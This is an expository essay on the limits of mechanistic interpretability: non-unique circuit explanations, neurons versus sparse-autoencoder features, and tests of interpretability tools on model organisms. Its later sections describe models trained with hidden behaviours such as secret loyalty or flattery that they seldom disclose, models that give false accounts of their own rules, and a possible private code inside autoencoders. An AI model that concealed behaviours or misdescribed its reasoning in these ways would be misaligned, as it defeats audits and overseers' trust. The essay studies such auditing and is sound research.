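Block's machine and a human speaker differ in what they are made of as well as in how they work. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that differ much less. They started with networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from sets of variations. A small network draws each picture by taking the coordinates of each point on a grid and returning a colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input on the grid.

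One of the pictures is a skull. The researchers rewrote its network in a standard layered form without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network of the same form, starting from random weights, for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull at 256 × 256 pixels. The two skulls look the same at every pixel.

Each unit inside these networks also has a value at every point, so its values form a picture too. In the bred network, the units' pictures become symmetrical in the early layers, and different units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, none of the 12 layers before the output shows the two halves of the skull as mirror images. The units show irregular patterns that combine into a skull only at the output.

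The difference matters when someone changes the networks. Adjusting one weight in the bred network can widen the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas adjusting one in the trained network only distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues chose their published examples to show both networks at their best, and released the rest. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. The disorder also remained when they used simpler units, and when they looked at combinations of units instead of single ones.

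*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that representations can be equivalent when people only observe them but differ when people intervene on them. Neural networks have an advantage over atoms here, because anyone can distinguish the two skull networks by looking inside them or changing a weight.

These networks are tiny, and people bred the organised ones over many generations, with symmetry appearing long before the skull did. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training always produces disorganised networks, and later work supports their caution. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) got partly organised networks from ordinary training by repeatedly removing units that nearly duplicated others and retraining the rest, in one case cutting 5,477 weights to 343. But this worked well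 only with a certain number of layers, which varied from picture to picture, and three standard ways of removing the same number of weights failed.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to draw a butterfly and a second to compress the first one's activations. They also trained the first network to make its activations easier to compress. The butterfly came out almost the same as with ordinary training, but the patterns inside the network became much more regular. How a network was trained can therefore be evidence about its mechanism, even when its output is not.

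### What success does rule out

Outputs still provide some evidence about a network's mechanism. A network that solves problems it was not trained on cannot simply be retrieving stored answers, and researchers can sometimes watch a network move beyond retrieval.

Sheppard and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, which uses only the numbers from 0 to 96 and starts again at 0 after 96. For example, 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 = 100, which is 3 more than 97. There are 97 × 96 = 9,312 such problems, since one cannot divide by 0. The researchers trained the network on some of these problems and tested it on others. After fewer than 1,000 steps, it got at least 99 per cent of the training problems right, but for tens of thousands of steps it got almost none of the test problems right. It reached 99 per cent on the test problems after about 79,000 steps.

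A table of the training answers would explain the early results but not the later ones. Tests on the training problems alone would have shown hardly any difference between step 1,000 and step 79,000. The change usually comes sooner when training also pushes the weights towards zero, which is a common practice. When Sheppard and colleagues added their pressure towards regular activations as well, it typically came about 12 times sooner. This fits the idea that a general method can replace memorised answers when training favours simpler solutions, though networks sometimes make the change without any pressure on their weights.

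Limits on memory also count against pure lookup. The orbit network was trained on 20 billion coordinates, each assigned to one of 7,000 bins. Recording a bin takes about 13 bits, so storing every coordinate would take roughly 260 billion bits. If each of the network's 109 million weights takes up 32 bits, they hold about 3.5 billion bits in total, less than a seventieth of that. A network could store the orbits much more compactly by exploiting their regular shapes, but it would then no longer be a pure lookup table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that neural networks generalise to the extent that they capture regularities in their data, and that these regularities give researchers something inside the network to explain.

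A network's success under changed conditions can rule out other mechanisms besides lookup. For example, three bodies of similar mass pull each other off any simple ellipse. If a network trained on single planets also predicted the paths of three such bodies, it could not be relying on ellipses alone. It might still use something other than Newton's law, but fewer possibilities would remain.

The hardest possibility to exclude is that a network uses a collection of rules that each work in some cases. Kumar and colleagues cite research on an Othello network that apparently relied on many such rules. One was roughly that if a player has just moved to square A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. Enough rules like this can handle positions that were not in the training data, and they need far less memory than a table of games.

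*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) connects such patchworks with an idea from the philosophy of science, that evidence for one part of a unified theory also supports the other parts. Correct sums about pencils are evidence that a network will get sums about ducks right if it adds all objects by one procedure, but they may be no evidence if it uses separate procedures. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three tries, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time.

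Three tries are not many, but the failure is more informative than the success. A single procedure for adding should give the same answer whatever the objects are, unless something goes wrong before the numbers reach it. GPT-4, the next major version, got both kinds of sum right. Its correct answers could mean that it had acquired one general procedure, or only that it had better coverage of sums about animals.

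## Rival mechanisms that pass the same internal tests

When several mechanisms could explain a network's outputs, researchers can look inside the network and experiment on its parts. These experiments rule out many candidates, but in networks small enough to check every candidate, several usually get perfect scores.

### Decodable, used, and for what

Hu and colleagues separate four claims about a network's parts, each of which needs more evidence than the one before. Suppose a network adds up shopping bills, and a researcher can calculate the running total from some of its units. The total is then decodable. If changing those units' activations changes the final bill, the network also uses them. The third claim is that the units have a specific role, such as adding each new price to the total. The fourth describes their organisation, meaning how they depend on the units that read the prices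 and the ones that produce the answer.

The ellipse that Liu and colleagues found in the orbit network supports only a claim of decodability. Intervening on part of a network can show that the network uses it, but the effect may be misleading about what that part does. When researchers suddenly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird stops singing properly. If they destroy the region permanently, the song soon recovers, so the sudden silencing must have disturbed other regions that can function without it. In language models, the effect can also be too small, because later components may partly compensate when researchers switch off an attention head (a component that carries information between words).

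Hu and colleagues therefore recommend stating exactly what a part is supposed to do and working out what else should change when that part is altered. If the units in the shopping network store the running total, adding 5 to the stored value halfway through should add 5 to the final bill, whatever the remaining items cost.

Finding out how parts are organised usually takes several experiments. In mice, a region on each side of the brain becomes active before a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the pattern it would have had without the interruption. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not return before the mouse had to move. These results suggest that either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other, which neither experiment could have shown alone.

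### One truth table, two formulas

The logical function XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Here are two ways to compute it:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
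| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formulas always give the same answer, so nobody could tell from a machine's outputs which one it uses. But their intermediate steps differ. When both inputs are 1, for example, both steps of the first formula are 1 and both steps of the second are 0.

A tiny network has two hidden units, p and q. Unit p has the value A + B, and unit q has the value A + B − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The output is p − 2q, and we read anything above 0.5 as 1. When A and B are both 1, p is 2 and q is 1, so the output is correctly 0.

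Researchers use two main tests to decide whether they have explained such a network. In the test for circuits, they delete everything outside the proposed circuit and run what is left. The circuit error is the proportion of cases in which its answer differs from the whole network's. If we delete q, the output is p, which is wrong only when both inputs are 1, so the circuit error is 1/4. A circuit containing both units has an error of 0.

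The other test checks whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. A researcher guesses that a certain unit holds the result of a certain step in a formula. She runs the network on one input, the source, and records the unit's value. Then she runs it on another input, the base, but replaces the unit's value with the recorded one. She makes the same swap in the formula and checks whether the two outputs match. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of all base and source pairs for which the outputs match.

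XOR has four possible inputs and therefore 16 pairs of base and source inputs. Suppose she guesses that q carries "A and B". With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), p stays at 1 and q becomes 1, so the network outputs −1, which we read as 0. In the first formula, "A or B" stays at 1 and "A and B" becomes 1, which also gives 0. All 16 pairs match, for an accuracy of 1. If she had instead guessed that q carries "A and not B" from the second formula, only 10 of the 16 would match, for an accuracy of 0.625. The test can therefore distinguish the two formulas in this network, even though both match its outputs.

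### Eighty-five perfect circuits

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether these tests always single out one explanation, a property they call identifiability. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 had zero error. They then looked for ways to label each unit in a circuit as a logical step, such as "and" or "or", so that the labels fitted the activations. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations in all.

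They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of units that could implement the steps of each. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

Larger networks had more rival explanations. As the number of units in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect placement.

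Training a network on several logical functions at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of functions rose from one to four. Beyond four, it did not fall significantly further. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall because a network that computes more functions has fewer spare units. A large language model has far more units than these networks but also performs far more tasks, so we can't infer from the two trends how many rival explanations to expect in one.

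One larger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, had two layers of 128 units followed by three layers of three. Only the small final part could be searched, and it contained 3,209 circuits that worked. Each should also work when joined to the intact earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many. But this shows only that a small part of a larger network has the same problem as a small network.

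### How different are the rivals?

Many of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 sets of labels for one circuit in a similar XOR network. In half of them, the first two units are labelled "not both" (call this P) and "neither" (call this Q). Two of the explanations are then:

- not (P implies Q)
- not ((P or Q) implies (P implies Q))

If neither input is 1, they are not both 1, so Q can be 1 only when P is. In normal use, "P or Q" therefore always has the same value as P. The two formulas would give different results only if someone forced P to 0 and Q to 1. If we merge the explanations that give every unit the same value on each of the four input combinations, the 24 become six.

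The six differ in where they divide a unit's activations into 0 and 1. The dividing points in the list imply that both first-layer units are most active when neither input is 1, less active when one is, and least active when both are. Such a unit means "neither" if the dividing point is high and "not both" if it is low. These look more like two ways of rounding the same number than like rival mechanisms. A more accurate description would be that the unit's activity falls as the number of 1s rises, but Méloux and colleagues allowed only labels with two values.

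The interventions also ruled out many candidates. The researchers tested 56 formulas for XOR in the same network, and only four had a perfect placement. But that still leaves more than one formula, and merging equivalent labels does not eliminate the many circuits that use different units.

### One model, thousands of analysts

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool would give compatible accounts of how a model works. Mahale studied GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on a task where the model must work out who receives something in a sentence. Given "When Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", for example, it should predict "Anna".

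An analyst looking for the circuit behind this ability must choose, among other things, how to rank the model's 32,491 connections, how to switch them off, and how to score the result. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of options, all taken from published work. In more than half of them, no circuit met the rule for deciding how large a circuit to keep. The other 7,561 each produced one, which a fixed program classified as small, medium or large and as lying mainly in early, middle or late layers.

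The most common statement, that the circuit was large and mainly in early layers, came from 41.1 per cent of the combinations. The second most common, that it was small and mainly in late layers, came from 28.5 per cent. The chance that two combinations agree is the sum of the squared shares of all nine statements that occurred (0.411² + 0.285² + ...), or about 0.268, so 73.2 per cent of pairs disagreed. When all circuits were scored in the same way, 59.4 per cent of pairs still disagreed. In half of all pairs, the two circuits shared at most 4 per cent of their connections.

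When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, 27 per cent of pairs of discovered circuits yielded different statements, against 42 per cent of pairs of random ones. The search was finding something real about the model, but its results were too inconsistent for an official document. Without the size restriction, random circuits appeared to do better, with only 67.7 per cent of pairs differing, because any random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every part of the model and so always yields the same statement.

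Mahale tested whether the different circuits all carry out the same mechanism by checking whether they got the same examples right. Two circuits agreed on this about 60 per cent of the time, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given how often each was right, so they were not interchangeable.

This also means that many of the circuits were poor explanations. Across circuit sizes, average accuracy ranged from 51 to 95 per cent. Méloux and colleagues' rivals all reproduced the network perfectly, but many of Mahale's fell far short of that. A stricter standard of accuracy might therefore have removed much of the disagreement. The largest circuits all yielded the same statement, but so did random circuits of that size. Mahale's results are strong evidence that current methods depend too much on the analyst's choices, and weaker evidence that GPT-2 has many equally good explanations. They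 also come from one old model and one task.

### Useful without being unique

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if people only want to predict or control a network. They mention a dispute over a method for finding algorithms in networks. Critics argued that the method's interventions could activate normally dormant pathways and so give a false picture of the mechanism. Its defenders replied, in part, that its explanations still allowed people to predict and manipulate the network.

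Some safety work needs no more than this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked out individual units in language models by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These units generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, and altering them changed a model's behaviour about as well as specially trained methods did. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into parts, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within 18 months.

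Being able to control a model by changing part of it is weak evidence about what that part represents. Researchers often steer a language model by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations. If adding a vector makes the model more polite, they may conclude that the vector represents politeness. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Someone who had tried only one strength would have been able to steer the model but would have been wrong about what the vector represented.

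Uniqueness also matters when someone wants to remove an ability. If several circuits can each produce the ability, disabling the one an analyst found may leave the others working. Shone and Dunlap tested methods meant to make models forget hazardous information and concluded that most seemed to hide it rather than remove it. A constructive empiricist can use a circuit as a tool without believing that it is the mechanism, but anyone who relies on the knowledge being gone needs the explanation to be right.

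### Explaining what was left out

A stricter test can reject some rivals. Suppose a network contains two copies of the small XOR network and adds their outputs. Each copy works alone, so each has a circuit error of 0, and an analyst could present either as the mechanism. Now suppose we run the whole network on (0, 1) but replace the left copy's output with its value for (0, 0). The right copy still supplies a 1, so the answer doesn't change. If the left copy alone had produced the answer, it would have become 0. Méloux and colleagues ran each of the 85 circuits with the rest of the network deleted, so some of them may be redundant parts of this kind.

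They think ideas from a theory called causal abstraction could help. Under this theory, an explanation must account for all the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving anything out. Interchange intervention accuracy comes from the same theory but is less demanding, because it tests only the units to which the researcher has assigned a step.

They did not test whether the full requirement would leave a single explanation, and they doubt that one is always available. Physicists, for example, can describe moving bodies with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but give identical predictions. A fuller account of a large network would also be much longer and therefore harder to understand.

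### Choosing the better explanation

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes rival explanations of a real research model. Two teams studying the same algorithmic task published mechanisms for the same model that each appeared valid but were inconsistent with each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing between such rivals by their explanatory virtues, which they define as properties that reliably indicate truth. These virtues include accuracy, simplicity, success on new data, and unification, which means accounting for many observations together.

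Another virtue on the list is being hard to vary. They score an explanation E as log Acc(E) − k(E), where Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data if E is true and k(E) measures E's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve its score. Both formulas built from P and Q fit the data perfectly, so log Acc(E) is 0 for both. If each logical operation adds 1 to k, the shorter formula scores −2 and the longer one −4. Replacing "P or Q" with P in the longer formula raises its score to −3, so it is not hard to vary.

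The shorter formula isn't necessarily the true one. The circuit contains a unit that fits the label "P or Q", and training may well have left the network with a redundant step. The trained network that drew a skull was much messier than necessary. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler circuits still left more than one explanation, and they question whether one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different account.

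Van Fraassen would object to the definition. In *The Scientific Image* he treats simplicity and explanatory power as reasons to use a theory, not as evidence that it is true. When two explanations are equally accurate, a preference for the simpler one has to come from the prior probabilities, as with the two theories of atoms. Some training methods favour simple solutions, and the preference may be reasonable for networks trained that way, but it needs support from cases where people know the mechanism independently.

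### What the rivals have in common

A researcher could also believe only what the surviving explanations share. Hu and colleagues cite research in which a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same during training and across models of different sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. The researcher could then believe in the algorithm without being sure which components matter, much as structural realists trust a theory's equations more than its account of what things are.

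This works quite well for the circuit with 24 sets of labels. All 24 are consistent with first-layer units that become less active as the number of 1s rises and later units that detect the case of exactly one. But rival explanations will always share some description if it is vague enough. All 45,000 explanations of Méloux and colleagues' first network share the description "it computes XOR", which we already knew from the network's outputs. A shared description is useful only if it rules out some mechanism that would produce the same outputs.

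### Neurons or learned features

An explanation also depends on which parts the researcher starts with. Anthropic (2023) argued that a network's neurons, its individual computing elements, are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many of them respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in the image-recognition network Inception v1 that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation for these mixtures was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping combinations.

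Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. However, Hu and colleagues note that these features are not unique. Autoencoders trained on the same model may learn different individual features, although each set as a whole covers much the same range of activations.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its evidence and that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases, and estimates that in one large language model about 90 per cent of these cases have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. Many neurons appear to mix jobs because their original job extended to related things during training. One neuron first detected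 the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

If that is right, the neuron is an example of an unconceived alternative, since researchers had taken "cats and cars" to be the only possible description. But the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges, and someone looking for a link between two things can usually find one. A stronger test is whether a description predicts something new. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion paper on another model, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues gave written descriptions of neurons to a second model. It could then tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent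 accuracy. They also say that some neurons do have several unrelated meanings.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron responds to a prompt about a password-cracking program and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and the neuron adds "John" to the answer in both cases. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. A neuron whose inputs seem unrelated can therefore look orderly to someone who studies its role.

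Explanations built from understandable neurons are not necessarily short. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92 per cent of the neuron activations they studied at each step while increasing the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. When inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on added error to 23 models, larger models in each family needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each word or part of a word rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Nobody could follow an explanation with 286,000 parts, but these results do not contradict the 90 per cent estimate, which inneratom-ai has yet to test.

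The two kinds of unit may also suit different parts of a transformer. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons. Learned features may not give simpler circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders do.

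Neurons are the same for every analyst, whereas features depend on how someone trained the autoencoder, so using neurons removes one source of disagreement. Other sources remain, since Méloux and colleagues built their 85 perfect circuits out of single neurons.

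## Testing interpretability tools on known mechanisms, then trusting them on unknown ones

Even if every analyst agreed on a network's circuit, they might all be relying on a misleading tool. Researchers can check for this by trying the tool on a system they already understand, much as Venetian senators tried Galileo's telescope on ships they could later see with the naked eye. If the tool does well, researchers then use it on systems nobody understands.

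### A chip that engineers understand completely

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested methods that neuroscientists use on brains by applying them to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, in an early Atari games console. Engineers know how the chip's 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches, work together. The simulation let Jonas and Kording record every transistor and disable any of them while the chip started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

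Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording similarly disabled the chip's transistors one at a time. Losing any one of 1,565 made no difference, and losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the few hundred others was needed for only one or two of the games. Someone who knew nothing about chips might wrongly conclude that some of these were dedicated to Donkey Kong, when they belong to general-purpose parts, such as circuits for adding numbers.

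Recording the transistors revealed little more. Some switched on more often at certain screen brightnesses, as a neuron in the visual system might, but the five that Jonas and Kording present have no direct role in setting the brightness. A statistical test for influence between regions of the chip correctly showed that the registers (small stores for numbers) affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic. For Pitfall, the test missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

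Many of the findings were true. For example, another method identified the chip's clock signal. But no method led to the account that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then does arithmetic or moves numbers around.

The first premise of Magnus's schema is that a method gives correct answers where people can check them. These methods did not do so, at least as ways of finding a mechanism. If a method can't deal with a processor, Jonas and Kording ask, "how could we expect it to work on our own brain?" Still, this result doesn't show that the methods fail on brains. Jonas and Kording are wary of generalising from processors, and they think disabling transistors would have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single sum instead of starting a game. But neuroscientists who use the methods can't cite success on a simpler system as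 a reason to trust them.

### Planting something to find

Researchers who study neural networks can make their own test cases by training a model to have a known behaviour. Such a model is called a model organism. The researchers then see whether an analyst who doesn't know the behaviour can discover it with a tool's help. The researchers usually know what the model does and which inputs matter, but not what algorithm it uses. A tool that passes this test can therefore help to find a behaviour, but may not be able to find the circuit that produces it.

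Researchers have tested several kinds of tool in this way. Gradient attribution calculates how sensitive a model's output is to a very small change in each part of its input. Sparse autoencoders give the analyst a list of the learned features that are active, each with a short description. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced natural-language autoencoders in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Each consists of two language models, one that describes an activation in words and another that tries to rebuild the activation from the description.

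Training rewards a natural-language autoencoder for rebuilding activations accurately, but does not explicitly reward true descriptions. In principle, its two models could use words as a private code, with meanings that differ from their ordinary ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions did become more informative during training, but people still have to test how far to trust them.

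### Ten answers and a hidden rule

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 versions of a small language model to follow hidden rules. Each model reads ten facts, for example about a car, and answers yes or no by a rule that depends on one to four of them. One rule might be to buy a red car only if it has more than 200 horsepower, and a car of any other colour only if it has less. An analyst, also a language model, sees the answers for ten cars and guesses the rule. Another model then uses the guess to predict the answers for 90 more cars.

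When the models had not learned to give explanations, analysts who saw only the ten answers got 75.0 per cent of the predictions right. Gradient attribution raised this to 77.9 per cent, and a refinement of it called relevance patching raised it to 79.7 per cent. With sparse autoencoders and three other internal tools, the figure stayed between 73 and 75 per cent.

The gains were small partly because an analyst who knows which facts matter still has to work out the thresholds, such as 200 horsepower. Relevance patching helped much more with identifying the facts, raising the analysts' score from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. With rules that used four facts, predictions were only 57 to 61 per cent correct whatever the tool, compared with 50 to 60 per cent for always giving a model's more common answer.

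Zhong and colleagues also had a coding agent search for a better method. After 78 experiments over about 25 hours, it had improved on relevance patching by only 1 or 2 percentage points, mostly within the margin of error.

### How better questioning can pass for insight

An analyst who succeeds with an internal tool may owe the success to something else, such as asking the model to explain itself and getting a true explanation. That method doesn't require looking inside the model. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder, and they designed Pando to expose it. Some of their models explain their real rule when prompted, some give no useful explanation, and some confidently describe a different rule.

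With the truthful models, analysts who asked for explanations got 81.8 per cent of their predictions right, more than with any internal tool. With the misleading models, asking for explanations lowered accuracy slightly, from 75.0 to 73.1 per cent, while relevance patching raised it to 78.7 per cent. Internal tools are therefore most useful when a model's explanations are unreliable.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can add:

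gain ≤ √(I/2)

The gain is the increase in accuracy for the best possible analyst. I is the information that the tool's reading adds about the model's answer to a new question, beyond what the analyst can get from the question, the earlier answers and any explanation. I is measured in natural units, in which the result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69. The best possible analyst gains nothing from a reading that adds no information, and at most 5 percentage points from one that adds 0.005 units (√(0.005/2) = 0.05).

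A real analyst may overlook a pattern in the ten answers, then notice it when a tool's output happens to include the right fact, even if the output contains no new information. To show that a tool reveals something about the inside of a model, researchers therefore have to compare it with the best results they can get by questioning the model without it.

To find out why most of the tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined what the tools' scores depended on. With relevance patching, whether the rule used a fact accounted for about 56 per cent of the variation in that fact's score. The logit lens converts activations partway through a model into the words they would favour if the calculation stopped there. With this tool, the type of fact, such as colour or brand, accounted for 47 per cent of the variation, and whether the rule used the fact accounted for only another 2 per cent. The logit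 lens mostly detected what the model had read, while relevance patching also detected what the model did with it. Hu and colleagues' distinction between information that can be decoded and information that a network uses therefore matters a great deal in practice.

Pando's models are small and their rules artificial, so a tool that does well on them might still fail on a large model. Zhong and colleagues are more worried about the tools that did badly, since real audits are likely to be harder.

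### Finding hidden behaviours

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours closer to those that worry safety researchers. They gave each of 56 versions of a much larger model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. The models seldom disclose these behaviours when asked. An investigator, again a language model, talked to each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

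The investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time by chatting alone. The tools that helped most used another language model to write many different prompts, without looking inside the model under study, and the best of them raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent.

Internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average in one group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but the rate stayed at about 34 per cent in a comparable group that had learned from example conversations. One internal tool, which shifts a model's activations in a direction associated with honesty, lowered the overall rate to 22.3 per cent.

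Some tools produced good evidence, but the investigator used them too little, could not tell the evidence from noise, or did not see what it implied. Magini's guests in Bologna had similar trouble with a telescope through which Galileo saw four moons. A low score may therefore reflect the user as well as the tool, and the first premise has to hold for the tool and its eventual user together. By that standard, AuditBench supports relying on some internal tools for some kinds of planted behaviour, but not on internal tools in general.

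### From planted behaviours to natural ones

Most of the odd things that language models do arise without anyone planting them. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones. They chose activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders because all three had helped people find planted behaviours.

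The researchers began by collecting oddities from real conversations. In one, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down, and adds the second number. For randomNum(10, 2), the rounded product ranges from 0 to 9, so the result ranges from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 tries. When the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the names "max" and "min" had apparently misled it.

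Thousands of investigations like this gave Karvonen and colleagues questions with known answers. Each question was whether a particular edit to a prompt would change how often a particular behaviour occurred. They counted the answer as yes if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points (Gemma's fell from 87 to 3 per cent) and as no if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. A predictor, usually the language model Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that the answer was yes, either unaided or with up to five uses of one of the tools.

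None of the tools improved the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with two models under study and with predictors from three companies. They also had another model adjust the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but the predictions still did not improve.

The predictors used the tools' readings. Some led them to the right answer, but others left out what mattered or misled them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions almost always mentioned both the thing to be edited and the behaviour, but only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour had a description stating that one caused the other.

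Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to find because they involve something that doesn't fit the context. If a model has a secret word, for example, an analyst can look at the concepts active just before it replies and pick out one that appears nowhere in the conversation. Gemma's mistake is harder to trace because the names "max" and "min" are in the prompt, along with many other things that might have caused the mistake, and the analyst has to work out which of them did.

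This matters for the second premise, that the reasons people have given for thinking the boundary matters are mistaken. Abbe's theory explained why microscopes have more trouble showing very small things correctly. Karvonen and colleagues similarly suggest a reason why natural behaviours may be harder for these tools, and their results fit it. Anyone who relies on the tools' success with planted behaviours must now answer this objection.

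### What the test leaves open

Karvonen and colleagues did not directly test whether the tools' readings were true. A reading might correctly indicate that Gemma was representing a range between two numbers but not help Opus, because Opus had already worked that out from the conversation. Some effects may also be impossible to predict without trying the edit, so nobody knows how much better the predictions could have been.

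The predictors were also not allowed to change the model's activations, because that would have been close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The study therefore doesn't cover methods that work by intervention. It also doesn't cover gradient attribution, which did best in Pando.

Defenders of the tools sometimes say their main use is to suggest explanations, which people can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four examples published by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. In one, a model replied in Russian to an English prompt, and the tool pointed to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. In all four cases, Opus could guess the explanation from a description of the behaviour alone. That weakens the defence, although a tool could still save time by indicating which guess to test first.

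A different method in the same study did carry over to new cases. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to answer the same sort of question about their own behaviour. Both improved on prompts from a source not used in training, and on a separate test with hints planted in the prompts. They roughly matched Opus or came close. In a further experiment, however, models trained on the same data about a different model predicted that model's behaviour as well as it predicted its own. The training had apparently taught the models how a model tends to behave, without drawing on any special access to their own workings.

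### The way researchers make the organism

Planting a behaviour can also damage the rest of a model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, trained new versions of 80 Pando models to follow the same rules. The originals had learned by imitating correct answers, while the new versions learned from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. The originals scored only 86 per cent as well as the ordinary model in general conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the ordinary model's. The new versions were much closer to the ordinary model in both respects.

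Wang and colleagues then tested nine tools on both sets. The logit lens tended to improve more on models that had recovered more of their general knowledge and conversational ability. Its poor results in Pando may therefore be partly due to damaged models.

Damage to a model can also make an internal tool look better than it is. When Wang and colleagues asked one of the original models to explain a decision, it gave no explanation, but its retrained counterpart gave one. A tool that outperforms questioning on the original model might not do so on the retrained one.

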